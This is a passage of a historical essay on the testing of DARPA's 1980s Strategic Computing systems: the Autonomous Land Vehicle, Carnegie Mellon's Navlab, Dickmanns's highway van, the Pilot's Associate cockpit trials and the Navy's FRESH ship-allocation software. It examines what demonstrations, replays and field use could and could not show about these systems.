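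The same pressure affected obstacle avoidance. Advanced Decision Systems, one of the planning contractors, wrote a program so closely fitted to roads that the company could not test it in a parking lot. Martin Marietta's engineers wrote a program with a similar limit. It relied on an assumed ground position and treated anything far enough above it as an obstacle. The National Academies found that this worked on fairly flat roads but was inadequate in open terrain, where the assumption was often wrong.

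DARPA had meant the vehicle as a test bed for university researchers, but preparing for demonstrations left little time for their experiments. Developing general methods required slow, repeated trials, for example to find the best way to divide an image into road and background. In July 1985 Martin Marietta proposed to run two vehicles, one for research and another that "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives". The proposal had little effect because the demonstrations already took all the company's capacity. Charles Thorpe, who led the road-following research at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the program's scientific goals.

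Lowrie and colleagues, engineers at the company, also saw the danger and warned in 1985 that the program would become shortsighted unless researchers concentrated on the general, long-range problems. The deadlines did have benefits. They forced the engineers to connect cameras, computers and steering within months, and the work outdoors exposed faults that had not appeared in the laboratory. By 1987 the company had rebuilt the vehicle to make parts of its software easier to exchange, and the vehicle had received several programs from Carnegie Mellon. The main problem was that once the vehicle could pass on its own track, the milestones gave the engineers little reason to make it work elsewhere.

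### Kanade's verdict and the cancellation

On November 6, 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He argued that the demonstration requirements had no connection to what the research could deliver, and that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques it could put together for a show.

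Kanade was not a neutral judge, since his university ran a rival vehicle and wanted its methods used. But the company's conservative choices support his description, and the rest of the panel apparently agreed with him. On the panel's advice, DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and stopped developing the vehicle. Martin Marietta would only maintain it as a test bed for researchers.

Few researchers came to work with the vehicle, and many preferred to collect images from its sensors and study them in their own laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the test bed running would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army showed little interest because it had no requirement yet for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the machine was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. He had misunderstood what a test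 bed was for, but his complaint shows how little a soldier had learned about military value from the demonstrations. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, and work stopped that winter.

### Carnegie Mellon's Navlab and Dickmanns's highway van

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, the Navlab, was a Chevrolet van with room for computers and researchers. The university wanted it for experiments, so an occasional failure would not embarrass anyone. Its top speed was 20 miles per hour, but in early tests it drove at 10 centimeters per second. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's top speed of 20 kilometers per hour was about 55 times that test speed.

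Thorpe and Kanade (1987), in *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon*, described a different way of testing. The team ran a video recorder on nearly every outing, in sun, rain, falling leaves, dusk and a partial solar eclipse. They picked the hardest images, ran their best programs on them, changed the programs and reran the whole set. They drove only after simulations had worked, first in the laboratory and then on the van's computers.

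The tests influenced the design of the software, which kept several color models for the road and several for its surroundings so that it could recognize wet, dry, sunny and shaded pavement as road. It updated the models after every picture. Each point in the image then "voted" for the road positions that would fit its color, and the software chose the position with the most votes. A few misread points therefore had little effect on the result.

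Thorpe and Kanade reported a failure rate "close to 0" and named three remaining causes of failure: leaves or snow that hid the road's color, sudden changes of light between pictures, and contrasts too strong for the camera. They did not give the number of runs, and the van drove slowly on a park path, so the figure does not show that the Navlab drove better than the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The list of causes is more useful because a user can learn from it when not to trust the machine. The Navlab's software also assumed a flat, straight road of constant width within each picture. The project stood out for how deliberately the team looked for conditions in which such assumptions would fail.

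In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich chose a narrower task and went much faster. Dickmanns recalls in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* that in 1987 their van drove more than 20 kilometers of empty Autobahn at up to 96 kilometers per hour, a speed limited only by its engine. The group used methods from control engineering. Their software predicted how the vehicle and the road ahead would move through the picture, so it needed to examine only small areas near the expected edges, which greatly reduced the computing required.

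Highways suit this method because they have clear edges and gentle curves. According to the National Academies, shadows, puddles and dirt could still interfere with the German system, and it did not detect obstacles. The van reached almost five times the top speed of DARPA's vehicle in the same year, but on a much easier road, so speed alone is a poor basis for comparing the two.

The later German tests were more informative. In 1995 the group's car drove more than 1,600 kilometers from Munich to Odense in Denmark, about 95 percent of it without help from the safety driver. The team recorded each intervention to find out what to improve next. The problems included construction sites, low sun, tunnels and cars cutting in. Needing help for the remaining 5 percent, about 80 kilometers, would have disqualified the car as a driverless vehicle.

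### Were vision and computers simply too weak?

The simplest explanation for the vehicle's shortfall is that nobody could have built what DARPA wanted in the 1980s. The National Academies put the computing power of such systems at about 100 million instructions a second in 1989, 100 to 1,000 times less than DARPA had estimated the vehicle's vision would need. Leighty and Lane reported that at 10 kilometers per hour the image processor was already near its limit and could not analyze the video and laser data at the same time. A program for the zero-bank method also existed, but the computers could not run it fast enough.

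Carnegie Mellon's experience supports this explanation. Its researchers had more freedom to experiment, yet in 1991 they still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. Even with fewer demonstrations, the program would probably not have produced a scout vehicle by 1990.

Autonomous driving later improved through better methods as well as faster computers. One such method was ALVINN, a neural network, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. It learned which image features mattered from examples of a person driving, so engineers no longer had to choose them by hand. The National Academies credit it with raising speeds on roads from 20 to more than 80 kilometers per hour by 1991. In 2005 a Stanford University car won a DARPA race across the desert, driving itself for almost seven hours (R&D World, 2025).

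I find this explanation convincing for the failure to build a working scout.

The slow computers of the time explain less about how the vehicle was tested than about how it performed. Even with a faster computer, DARPA would not have known how often the vehicle failed, or how it would do on a road its engineers had never seen. In 1985, with the technology then available, DARPA could have required a count of failures and a run on an unfamiliar road.

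Driverless cars are now an ordinary service in some places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo, which Alphabet owns, was operating in 14 cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that the company's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone, or about 51,000 a day. Ride counts don't show whether the cars are safe. To measure safety, Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Dickmanns had expected accident statistics of this kind to decide whether autonomous cars would be accepted. These statistics come from everyday trips in traffic that engineers did not arrange, and they include failures as well as successes.

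## Simulator trials of the Pilot's Associate

Mistakes by the Pilot's Associate were harder to recognize than those of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which observers could see leaving the road. The same advice could be right for a pilot who was attacking and wrong for one who was trying to get home, so the software had to work out what the pilot was doing before it could help. Testers needed to know this as well to judge whether the advice was right.

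Two teams began building versions of the Pilot's Associate in 1986. Lockheed led a team of eight companies and universities that worked on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three that worked on attacks against ground targets. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed's team and $8.8 million to McDonnell's. Roland and Shiman report that both companies paid half the costs because they expected the work to help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

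### How five programs produced advice

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes the five cooperating programs as two assessors, two planners and an interface to the pilot. The system status assessor interpreted the aircraft's condition, and the situation assessor interpreted events outside it. The mission planner proposed routes, and the tactics planner proposed ways to attack or evade. The pilot-vehicle interface selected what to show the pilot and interpreted the pilot's actions.

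Suppose a fuel valve sticks. System status diagnoses the fault, mission planning finds a route that the usable fuel can cover, and the interface proposes the new plan to the pilot. If the pilot accepts, the plan becomes "active" and the interface displays what the pilot needs to carry it out. Boys, an engineer at Texas Instruments, described managing this flow of information as the interface's primary goal.

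The most detailed account of the interface is *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* (Rouse and Hammer, 1990), a study for NASA by two engineers at Search Technology, which had helped to build the interface. The study describes two ways the interface chose displays. One used small routines called message experts, each of which detected one kind of event, such as a stall in the engine's compressor. These routines rarely exceeded 50 lines of code, so engineers could easily read and correct them.

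Other displays depended on the pilot's active plans. A normal landing, for example, might require a map of the airport and its radio frequencies. These displays were harder to check because a wrong one could mean either that the software had misjudged what the pilot was doing or that it had judged correctly but connected the plan to the wrong information.

### Conflicting advice and the plan and goal graph

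According to the Good Science Project, each expert system pursued its own objective, and together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. In a hypothetical case, a missile is approaching and the tactics planner recommends a dive at full power. The mission planner, which has to protect the fuel reserve, recommends staying high and flying slowly. Engineers who tested each planner against its own objective would find nothing wrong with either.

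Separate development also duplicated knowledge. The tactics planner and the interface, for instance, each had their own description of a given tactic. Miller and Riley, two Honeywell researchers, explain in a workshop volume edited by Taylor and Reising (1995), *The Human-Electronic Crew*, that several engineers had to write these descriptions and keep them closely coordinated. New tactics and equipment meant the descriptions kept having to change. If someone updated a tactic in the planner but not in the interface, the pilot could get new advice with the old displays.

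Lockheed's team developed the plan and goal graph to make the advice more coherent. It was a network of things a pilot might do and the reasons for doing them, with actions at the bottom and plans and goals above. It had three kinds of link:

- An *interpretation link* connected an action or plan to a higher plan or goal that could explain it.
- An *exclusion link* prevented two plans from being active together when that would make no sense, such as a normal landing and a landing with limited engine thrust.
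- An *information link* connected a plan to what the pilot needed to know while carrying it out.

When the pilot acted, the software searched upward from that action, applying the rule attached to each link to find a plan that fitted the current conditions. It then looked for a goal that the plan would serve, and continued until it reached a plan or goal that was already active. If it found a new plan, it used the exclusion links to remove any active plan that contradicted it.

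The other expert systems could then fit their advice to the pilot's apparent aim. If the graph indicated an attack, they could delay a suggestion to turn back to save fuel. The method had trouble with plans that a pilot stopped pursuing, because no new action contradicted the old plan. Rouse and Hammer wrote that the software needed another mechanism for such cases.

### Four reasons to raise the landing gear

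Rouse and Hammer illustrate the graph with the landing gear lever. A pilot might raise the gear as part of any of four plans: to climb after takeoff, to abandon a landing and try again, to retract gear that has failed to lock and lower it again, or to land on the aircraft's belly. The rules in this table are simplified illustrations, and the exceptions draw on situations Rouse and Hammer describe.

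| Plan | A sensible-looking rule | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | After takeoff, a climbing pilot raises the gear | With failing hydraulics, a pilot may leave it down and land again immediately |
| Go around | Near the runway, a pilot who gives up a landing speeds up and raises the gear | The pilot may leave it down if it was hard to lock |
| Retract and retry | If the gear does not show as locked, a pilot who raises it is trying again | The sensor may be broken, and the pilot may be going around with gear that works |
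| Belly landing | If no more than one of the three wheels works after several tries, the pilot raises them all with the lever | On some aircraft the emergency air supply, normally used to lower the gear, might raise it once after a hydraulic failure |

Lowering the gear is also hard to interpret. A rule might treat it as part of a normal landing whenever the aircraft is below 2,000 feet and descending slowly enough. The 2,000 could be wrong, but that is easy to correct. Altitude could also be the wrong thing to measure, for instance when the runway is on a plateau, and then no number will work well. Rouse and Hammer suggest using the distance from the runway instead.

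Another easy mistake would be to write a rule that infers a low-thrust landing from an engine fault. A fault is a reason for the pilot to make such a landing, but it doesn't show that the pilot is making one. A pilot practicing for an emergency also makes a low-thrust landing with healthy engines, so the rule should check how much thrust the pilot is using.

The correct interpretation of a pilot's action sometimes depends on what happens next. If a pilot lowers the landing gear a second time and it locks, the action was part of a normal landing, but if it fails to lock, the pilot may have to retract it and try again. The gear takes a few seconds to lock, and until then neither a person nor a computer, however fast, can tell which case applies.

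Asking pilots for better rules did not always help, because they tended to answer whatever the engineers asked, even if it was the wrong question. For example, engineers might ask at what range the interface should report that one radar dot was really two aircraft. A pilot could name a range, but the right answer depended on who was attacking whom.

The way engineers recorded this knowledge also made the result harder to validate. They began with forms that pilots and other specialists filled in by hand, then heavily restructured the material to make the software work, rarely asking the specialists whether the changes were suitable. Later they often corrected the software during a conversation without recording the original comment. Rouse and Hammer considered such comments nearly worthless compared with the working knowledge base, but they would have given testers a record of what pilots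 wanted that was independent of the software.

General principles from pilots, by contrast, were too vague to program. Zenyuh, Small and colleagues, also at Search Technology, report in Taylor and Reising's volume that the principles often referred to things like stress or high mental workload, which the computer could not measure. They addressed this by tying a principle to a recognizable situation. "Reduce workload" might become a requirement that the gear be fully extended on final approach, so that the software could alert a pilot who had not lowered it.

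They treated "The system must never seize control from the pilot" in the same way. After several revisions, the requirement allowed the software to take over when the aircraft was about to hit the ground and recovery was beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities. This is much closer to a specification, but someone still has to define what is beyond a pilot's mental abilities. Even the landing-gear requirement has exceptions, such as a deliberate belly landing. Rouse and Hammer thought a message was acceptable then, as long as it did not imply the pilot had made an error.

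### The demonstrations of 1988, 1989 and 1992

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. The software identified a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised on evasive action, and released flares. The Good Science Project reports that it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, advice that a pilot needed within 5 seconds would have taken about 30 seconds on average.

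This was not behind schedule. Much of the software was not running on the fastest machines, and the planners expected to move it by about 1990 to parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. According to Roland and Shiman, McDonnell's team performed poorly at the same stage. Boeing also showed prototypes in 1988. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes four expert systems that Boeing ran both on their own and connected to an engineering flight simulator.

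Lockheed's demonstration showed that the programs could work together on a varied set of problems, which was an achievement. It could not show whether the system helped a pilot in combat, because the system ran at one-sixth speed, too slowly for a pilot to fly a fight normally. It was also a single pass, so, like the land vehicle's demonstrations, it gave no failure rate.

DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and develop a low-risk product for an existing aircraft, using computers already available. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning with imperfect sensor data. By then engineers had rewritten programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster machines. To reach full speed, the team also replaced its loosely connected design with a more conservative one in which the programs shared memory.

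The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success". But Carl Lizza, who had managed the project for the Air Force, considered the program a failure and complained that the displays did not behave intelligently. Both verdicts were possible because the loose statement of work had left the project without an agreed measure of good advice.

### Twenty-two problems in 37 minutes

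Rouse and Hammer had meanwhile tried a more searching kind of test. Their question was how the software's "models", its representations of aircraft, pilots and operations, could differ from reality. They identified ten types of modeling limit. Four concern the model itself:

- An *incomplete* model lacks a relationship that matters.
- An *inaccurate* model has the right form but fits reality poorly, perhaps because a number is wrong.
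- An *incompatible* model is correct but in a form that the rest of the system cannot use properly.
- An *incorrect* model fits so badly that engineers have to replace it.

The other six concern inputs and outputs. Either can have unexpected values, omit something relevant or include something irrelevant.

Their test used a recording of a simulated mission. Four advanced fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase, flying high to draw off or destroy any aircraft that threatened the F-15Es. A retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft watched the three main cockpit screens and pointed out anything that seemed wrong. An experimenter also asked him about displays that looked questionable. The researchers noted the time of each comment, then replayed the mission and examined the messages between the computers to find the cause.

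They had planned to trace each complaint backward through the plan and goal graph, from the unwanted display to the information requirement behind it, and then to the plan behind that requirement. At each step they would check whether the link was wrong or the software had activated the wrong plan.

The pilot and the researchers found 22 problems in 37 minutes. In the table of results, Rouse and Hammer label six of them as missing inputs, three as incorrect models and three as incompatible models. Two are missing outputs, two are incomplete models and two are matters of pilot training. The remaining four are an inaccurate model, an unanticipated output, a programming bug and an inconsistency. These are some of the examples:

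| Type | What happened | What the design lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Messages announced routine steps, such as tuning a radio | A way to decide whether the pilot needed to know |
| Unanticipated output | The software proposed an "LO-cell-formation" | A plan name the pilot recognized |
| Inaccurate | A threat at the edge of the screen was only partly visible | A small safety margin in the assumed screen size |
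| Missing output | The pilot's own aircraft stayed low on the map, hiding friendly aircraft behind it | A way to move the symbol toward the center |
| Missing input | Two labels appeared on top of each other | Use of the fact that both threats belonged to one group |
| Incomplete | Two displays swapped places for no useful reason | Any allowance for how a sudden change distracts a pilot |

The most serious example came late in the mission, when an enemy fired a missile that homes in on radar signals. The pilot could defeat it by turning off his radar, but his own missile was in the air and still needed the radar's guidance. He had to keep the radar on until his missile could guide itself, so he needed to see both missiles at once.

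The software responded only to the defensive situation. It zoomed the center screen in to a range of 50 nautical miles to show the incoming missile, and the pilot could no longer see his own attack. Another screen switched to a side view, which the designers had intended for missiles fired from the ground. This missile came from another aircraft, so the side view showed little more than a line. The software had followed its rules, but the designers had not written a rule for attacking and defending at the same time.

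The interface also had no way to represent the pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were. At one point he could barely see two other fighters on the center screen, and another view did not show all the bombers, even though his mission was to escort them.

Only one problem, the one about screen size, came from a wrong parameter. This surprised Rouse and Hammer, because the interface had more than 500 information requirements with five to ten parameters each, or at least 2,500 parameters. They concluded that most of what the designers had planned worked acceptably. The planned tracing was of little use because it usually ended at a requirement that the knowledge base could not express, so there was no faulty link to find. Checking the existing rules for contradictions would have missed these problems for the same reason.

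Rouse and Hammer saw two underlying causes. One was that designers had thought of the system as a set of functions and overlooked some of the choices it had to make. For example, they had considered when the software should take over a task from the pilot but had not treated announcing the takeover as a separate decision. The other was that many decisions used too few inputs. A rule that chooses a map's range only from the positions of incoming missiles will fail whenever something else on the map matters.

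### How much one pilot's complaints can prove

Rouse and Hammer stressed that they had used only one pilot and one scenario. One competent observer can be enough to find a fault, and the missing bombers would be just as much of a problem if more pilots had taken part. The total of 22 problems is much weaker evidence than the individual faults. The rate of one problem every 1.7 minutes is a poor guide to other missions, and the table of results refers back to an earlier entry six times, so the 22 problems had at most 16 separate causes.

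The pilot knew the mission, the displays and the Pilot's Associate very well, which helped him notice subtle faults but also meant he could overlook things that would confuse a newcomer. A second pilot would have given some idea of what he missed. If the second had also found 22 problems, and only 11 were the same, the two would have found 33, and probably more would have remained.

The researchers treated the pilot's judgment as correct whenever he disagreed with the software. They needed some standard, and an experienced pilot was a reasonable choice. But pilots differ in how much information they like on their displays, so with only one pilot, the researchers could mistake a personal preference for a design fault.

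Rouse and Hammer did not follow their rule strictly. They attributed two complaints to lack of training, because the map had zoomed out to 200 nautical miles as intended when no threats were near, but they conceded that the display could mislead a pilot if the sensors covered only 100 miles. Their company had helped build the interface, so an independent judge would have been useful for such cases.

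The most serious limit was that the mission was a recording, so the retired pilot could not change course, reject a plan or try something unexpected. The person who had flown the original mission was not an expert and had chosen some displays just to show off the system. Several of the retired pilot's complaints turned out to be about those choices rather than the software's.

The recording was also an easy test of the plan and goal graph, because the interface did not have to infer a plan that the planners had already proposed and the person flying had accepted. Rouse and Hammer would have liked to run the interface without the planners, but the recorded data did not allow it. The study is therefore much better evidence of which displays the designers forgot than of how well the software recognized a pilot's intentions.

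The pilot's silence was also weak evidence that a rule was right, because he may not have noticed a fault in the display. Rouse and Hammer wanted to add reverse tests, offering a display that he should not want according to the rules. His refusal would support the rules. They found such tests hard to devise during a mission, so the results are mainly complaints and cannot show what share of the software's choices was good.

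### Slow computers and missing requirements

Faster computers would have fixed the delay in the 1988 demonstration, but the software also lacked a rule requiring it to keep the pilot's own missile in view and a way to determine which plan name a pilot would recognize. The designers could have specified both with the technology they had, and many of the corrections were small.

The Good Science Project reports that the technology could not reliably identify certain enemy maneuvers or predict the positions that would result from them. This was a limit on capability, since the builders knew what they wanted but could not achieve it. At least in principle, they could ask only their own pilot, not the enemy, what he was doing.

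Some cases fall in between. To show an attack and a defense together, the software needs more than another input, because it also has to decide what to leave out when the screen is full. More rules would also have slowed a system that was already too slow. The builders already knew about the unnecessary messages but had not had time to fix them.

Slow computing also made validation harder. Rouse and Hammer used a recording partly because a live run would have been several times slower than real time. Pilots flying freely with the assistant would have created situations the designers had not planned for, and such situations reveal missing requirements. The omissions were therefore harder to find, although slow computing did not cause them.

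### Later trials in Europe and the Army's helicopter version

Other countries tested similar assistants. In Taylor and Reising's volume, Davies of British Aerospace describes a trial in which nine aircrew watched a British mission aid handle a fixed scenario. They readily accepted its management of fuel and time, but eight wanted it to change the route only when told to. Two were concerned that it left out things they would consider, such as the weather. Davies was careful to call the trial a "hands-off preview". A German assistant for instrument flying was flown in a test aircraft, where pilots accepted it well and considered its warnings justified.

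The US Army applied the lessons of the Pilot's Associate in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program for a two-person attack and scout helicopter. Helicopters can stop and hover, so their crews do things in a less predictable order than fighter pilots. Miller and Riley explain that the designers therefore focused more on tracking the crew's goals, which they expected to be easier than identifying the exact plan.

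Four small lighted buttons in the cockpit showed the software's estimate of what the crew was doing. One showed the overall mission situation, and the other three showed the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the software. If the software was wrong, a crew member could press a button to correct it. This partly solved the landing-gear problem, because the software no longer relied entirely on guesses.

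*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, which Miller wrote with Matthew Hannen of Boeing (1999), reports trials held in February and March 1998. Eight pilots in four crews averaged 10.8 hours of training in the simulator and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, half with the associate and half without it. People played the wingmen, the artillery and the operations center, and the crews chose their own tactics on the full missions.

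Both versions of the cockpit had the same advanced sensors and conventional automation, so any difference should have come from the associate. The researchers varied which version a crew flew first, to prevent practice from favoring either version. This was close to the comparison DARPA had proposed in 1983, although it took place in a simulator.

The main results came from questionnaires:

- **Usefulness:** The researchers had set a passing score of 3.5 out of 5 before the trials. Three of the four display functions they tested reached it.
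- **Workload:** On a standard rating scale, average workload was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the associate had no effect.
- **Effectiveness:** Pilots rated their effectiveness on four kinds of mission task more than half a point higher, on a five-point scale, with the associate.
- **Corrections:** Pilots said that they overrode or corrected the displays somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then".
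- **Acceptance:** Pilots could turn the display functions off, but all eight left them on throughout the full missions.

The researchers tested how well the software inferred pilots' intentions on only one task, reacting to an unexpected enemy. Pilots thought it usually recognized this task when it should, but said it sometimes switched to the task when they meant to fly on past the threat. The developers had run out of time and money before they could include another function, which would have automatically divided work between the crew and the computer.

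These trials were much better than the replay study. They had more pilots, a fair comparison, a passing score fixed in advance, and crews who could do things the designers had not expected. But eight pilots is still a small sample, the pilots knew when they were flying with the associate, and the system's developers ran the test.

A larger weakness is that all these results are opinions. A pilot can feel less busy and still miss a target. When pilots rated their own performance on the workload questionnaire, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two cockpits. Miller suggested that pilots may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the equipment they had. Because that is plausible, the ratings cannot show whether the associate improved performance.

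Riley's experiments, which Miller and Riley summarize in Taylor and Reising's volume, give a reason for caution about pilots' acceptance of automation. Students and airline pilots played a simple computer game with two tasks, one of which they could automate. When the automation failed, the students quickly stopped using it, but more than a third of the airline pilots in one experiment kept using it throughout the failures.

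The helicopter pilots may have had better reasons to leave their associate on, but their choice does not prove that its decisions were right. Simulator measurements could have provided stronger evidence, for example by showing how often the software misidentified a crew's intentions and how those errors affected the crew. In 1999 Miller's team was still analyzing the performance data.

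## Planning software tried by working military staffs

Naval officers at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor tried DARPA's planning software on the real fleet, whereas the helicopter crews had tried their electronic associate on missions that researchers had prepared. The Good Science Project considers the naval programs a more clear-cut success than the Pilot's Associate. The usual evidence is a single comparison, in which work that had taken the staff fifteen hours took ninety minutes with the software.

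### The test room at Pearl Harbor

The Navy's developers installed their computers in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters in 1985 and had the test bed running by March 1986. The room received the same data as headquarters, but the developers isolated it so that their work could not accidentally affect real ships. According to Roland and Shiman, experienced officers and technicians tried the software under working conditions and told the developers what to improve.

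The first program the staff tried was the Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH, which arrived in June 1986. It monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped the staff decide which ship to send where. Two months later, the developers demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy, along with a program that interpreted typed questions and had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including naval terms and proper names.

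The fullest description of FRESH in use comes from a naval officer's master's thesis, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988), which examined what would have to change before the Atlantic Fleet could use the program too. Sherwood visited Pearl Harbor and watched the staff work with FRESH. An engineer from Texas Instruments had questioned Pacific Fleet officers about how they made decisions, and the company's programmers had turned the answers into rules. They delivered a new version every 45 to 90 days, so an officer who complained about a fault could hope to see it corrected within a few months.

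### How FRESH found a replacement ship

When a ship broke down, the staff had to decide whether it could still do its job and, if not, which ship should replace it. FRESH helped in four steps:

1. **Report.** The ship reported the damage and a rating of its readiness. In early 1988 the staff still typed these damage reports into FRESH by hand.
2. **Alert.** FRESH compared the rating with a threshold that the staff had set, and issued an alert if the ship fell short.
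3. **Search.** FRESH looked for other ships that could carry out the mission. It took account of the Navy's limits on time away from home, which allowed six months on deployment and then required twelve months of operating from the home port.
4. **Ranking.** FRESH listed the candidates in order of their ability to do the mission and explained the order. An officer could then ask what each ship would miss if it were diverted, and how much fuel the trip would cost.

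In one practice scenario in Sherwood's thesis, the cruiser *Jouett* and the destroyer *Chandler* are about to cross the Sea of Okhotsk, close to the Soviet Union, to assert the right of free passage. *Chandler* then develops a propulsion problem that will take two weeks to repair. An officer asks FRESH which ships are within 500 miles, then looks more closely at *Callaghan*, a destroyer of the same class, asking about its readiness, equipment and existing schedule.

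Most of this is looking up facts and comparing them. The machine judgment is in ranking the ships. Suppose one destroyer is two days away and has a faulty radar, while another has everything the mission requires but is six days away. A rule can exclude ships that lack essential equipment, but someone still has to decide how many days of delay a working radar is worth.

FRESH also let officers ask "what if" questions without changing the real records. They could find out, for example, what would happen if a cruiser missed its deployment and which weapons the rest of the group would then lack. Sherwood considered this the program's greatest strength. The Atlantic Fleet's staff seldom attempted such questions because answering them by hand took too long.

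### Where the ninety-minute figure comes from

The Good Science Project repeats the figures of fifteen hours and ninety minutes, which also appear in Roland and Shiman's history. In a note, Roland and Shiman cite DARPA's annual reports on the program and its 1987 plan as the sources for their account of this period. The figures therefore come from the agency that was paying for FRESH and had to justify the expense to Congress.

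A tenfold gain in speed is plausible for work that consists largely of searching through records. Sherwood saw decisions about damaged ships take minutes with FRESH, compared with several hours by hand. In the Atlantic Fleet, finding a replacement could take several people a full working day or longer.

The figure is hard to interpret because Roland and Shiman do not say which tasks took fifteen hours or when the measurement began. This matters most for scheduling. FRESH was supposed to produce five-year schedules from which the staff could derive their quarterly ones. Instead, the staff spent weeks or months preparing quarterly schedules by hand before FRESH could extend them. If the measurement began when FRESH received those schedules, it would leave out most of the work.

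There is much less evidence about the quality of the advice. Sherwood wrote that FRESH had to match the headquarters staff in both speed and quality, and that preliminary results showed it did, but the observation he offered in support was about speed. He also said he had not designed his research to prove FRESH effective.

The fleet's goals for FRESH help explain the imbalance. Sherwood's list includes more consistent decisions, less influence from emotion and a better view of long-term consequences, but he called faster decisions the most important goal. The goals include no target for how often FRESH should choose the same ship as an experienced officer, or for how much better its choice should be.

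The Navy had also written 22 practice requests for people learning to use the program. In one, the user asks for the two best replacements for a damaged ship and then asks why FRESH ranked the first one higher. The expected output is a ranked list with an explanation. The exercise does not state which ship should come first, so it could test an officer's use of the menus but not whether the advice was worth following.

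FRESH may well have improved the staff's decisions as well as speeding them up, since a program can check every ship in the fleet, including any that a tired officer might overlook. The Navy could have tested this by giving 50 past breakdowns to two groups of officers, one with FRESH and one without, and asking senior commanders to grade the choices without knowing which group had made them. The commanders would sometimes have disagreed, but their disagreements would have shown how far the Navy had a standard for a good choice.

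### Faults that appeared in daily use

Roland and Shiman write that by 1987 the Navy was routinely using FRESH to monitor its ships, but in March 1988 Sherwood described its operational use as "very limited". Both descriptions can be correct, because FRESH's main daily use was the narrow task of listing ships with poor readiness ratings for the staff's regular meeting.

Even this simple list had a serious omission, because it showed that a ship was in trouble but not why. Officers had to query FRESH further to learn the cause, which might be a major equipment failure or a lack of training in one area. The program already held much of this information, so the shortcoming was in what its designers had programmed it to report.

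The records contained worse problems. Some entries were duplicated, wrong or blank. For every ship in a class, the Navy had given FRESH a description of the first ship's equipment, as if the ships were identical. The Navy office that kept the master records estimated that five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment.

This could have undermined the decision about the Sea of Okhotsk. The mission required particular radars and a towed sonar. FRESH could have recommended *Callaghan* because the first destroyer of its class carried this equipment, even if *Callaghan* did not. Testing the ranking rules alone would not have revealed the error, because the rules would have worked as intended.

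Other faults came from assumptions about how the fleet operated. FRESH built its five-year schedules around the largest ship in each group, usually an aircraft carrier, as if the same smaller ships would always sail with it. But a destroyer needs maintenance at different times from a carrier. Sherwood thought a destroyer's schedule might be reliable for the first year but deserved little trust after that.

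A demonstration would probably have missed most of these faults. Its organizers can choose a few ships, correct their records beforehand and ask questions they know the program can answer. The staff at Pearl Harbor had to use whatever records they had, and they needed answers about whichever ship broke down that day. They also knew the fleet well enough to notice that a radar was on the wrong ship.

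Daily use was still an unsystematic way to find errors. An officer could spot a ship with the wrong radar, but might not notice that FRESH had ranked the second-best ship first. If the staff sent that ship and the mission went well, nobody would learn that another would have been better. Sherwood reports that when an answer looked wrong, the developers often could not tell whether the program or the records were at fault, which almost doubled the time they needed to fix the error.

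### The four companion programs

The Navy had planned four more expert systems for Pearl Harbor. Roland and Shiman describe their purposes and how far each had progressed by 1987:

| Program | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor readiness and help allocate ships | In use |
| CASES | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces | Work began in August 1987, nearly a year late |
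| CAMPSIM | Simulate the results of different courses of action | Work was due to begin in 1988 |
| OPGEN | Write plans to carry out a given strategy | Work was due to begin in 1988 |
| STRATUS | Help devise strategy for a whole theater of war | Work was due to begin in 1988 |

The reported success therefore came from FRESH, the program that had least to do with the enemy. Most of the analysis and planning that DARPA had promised in 1983 was assigned to the four other programs, which had barely started or not started at all when FRESH earned its reputation. Congress's cuts to DARPA's research budget probably caused the delay to CASES, so the delay is not evidence that the program was too difficult to build.

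The Good Science Project says that the Navy tested some of the later programs until they were ready for use. This would be a larger achievement than FRESH, but the Good Science Project gives no results for the quality of the programs' advice.

### Carnegie Mellon's invented data

A separate system, which DARPA called the Combat Action Team, went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. The software was meant to watch for threats to a group of warships and recommend responses. It was also meant to have a part that would interview experienced officers and turn their answers into new rules. The Navy concluded from exercises in May that the software was useful, and in August the carrier left with an improved version for six months in the western Pacific.

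The software could not keep up with events as they happened, which is a severe limit for a program that warns of attacks. Roland and Shiman still report that it showed promise. Budget cuts also kept DARPA's battle management programs from getting the expected parallel computers.

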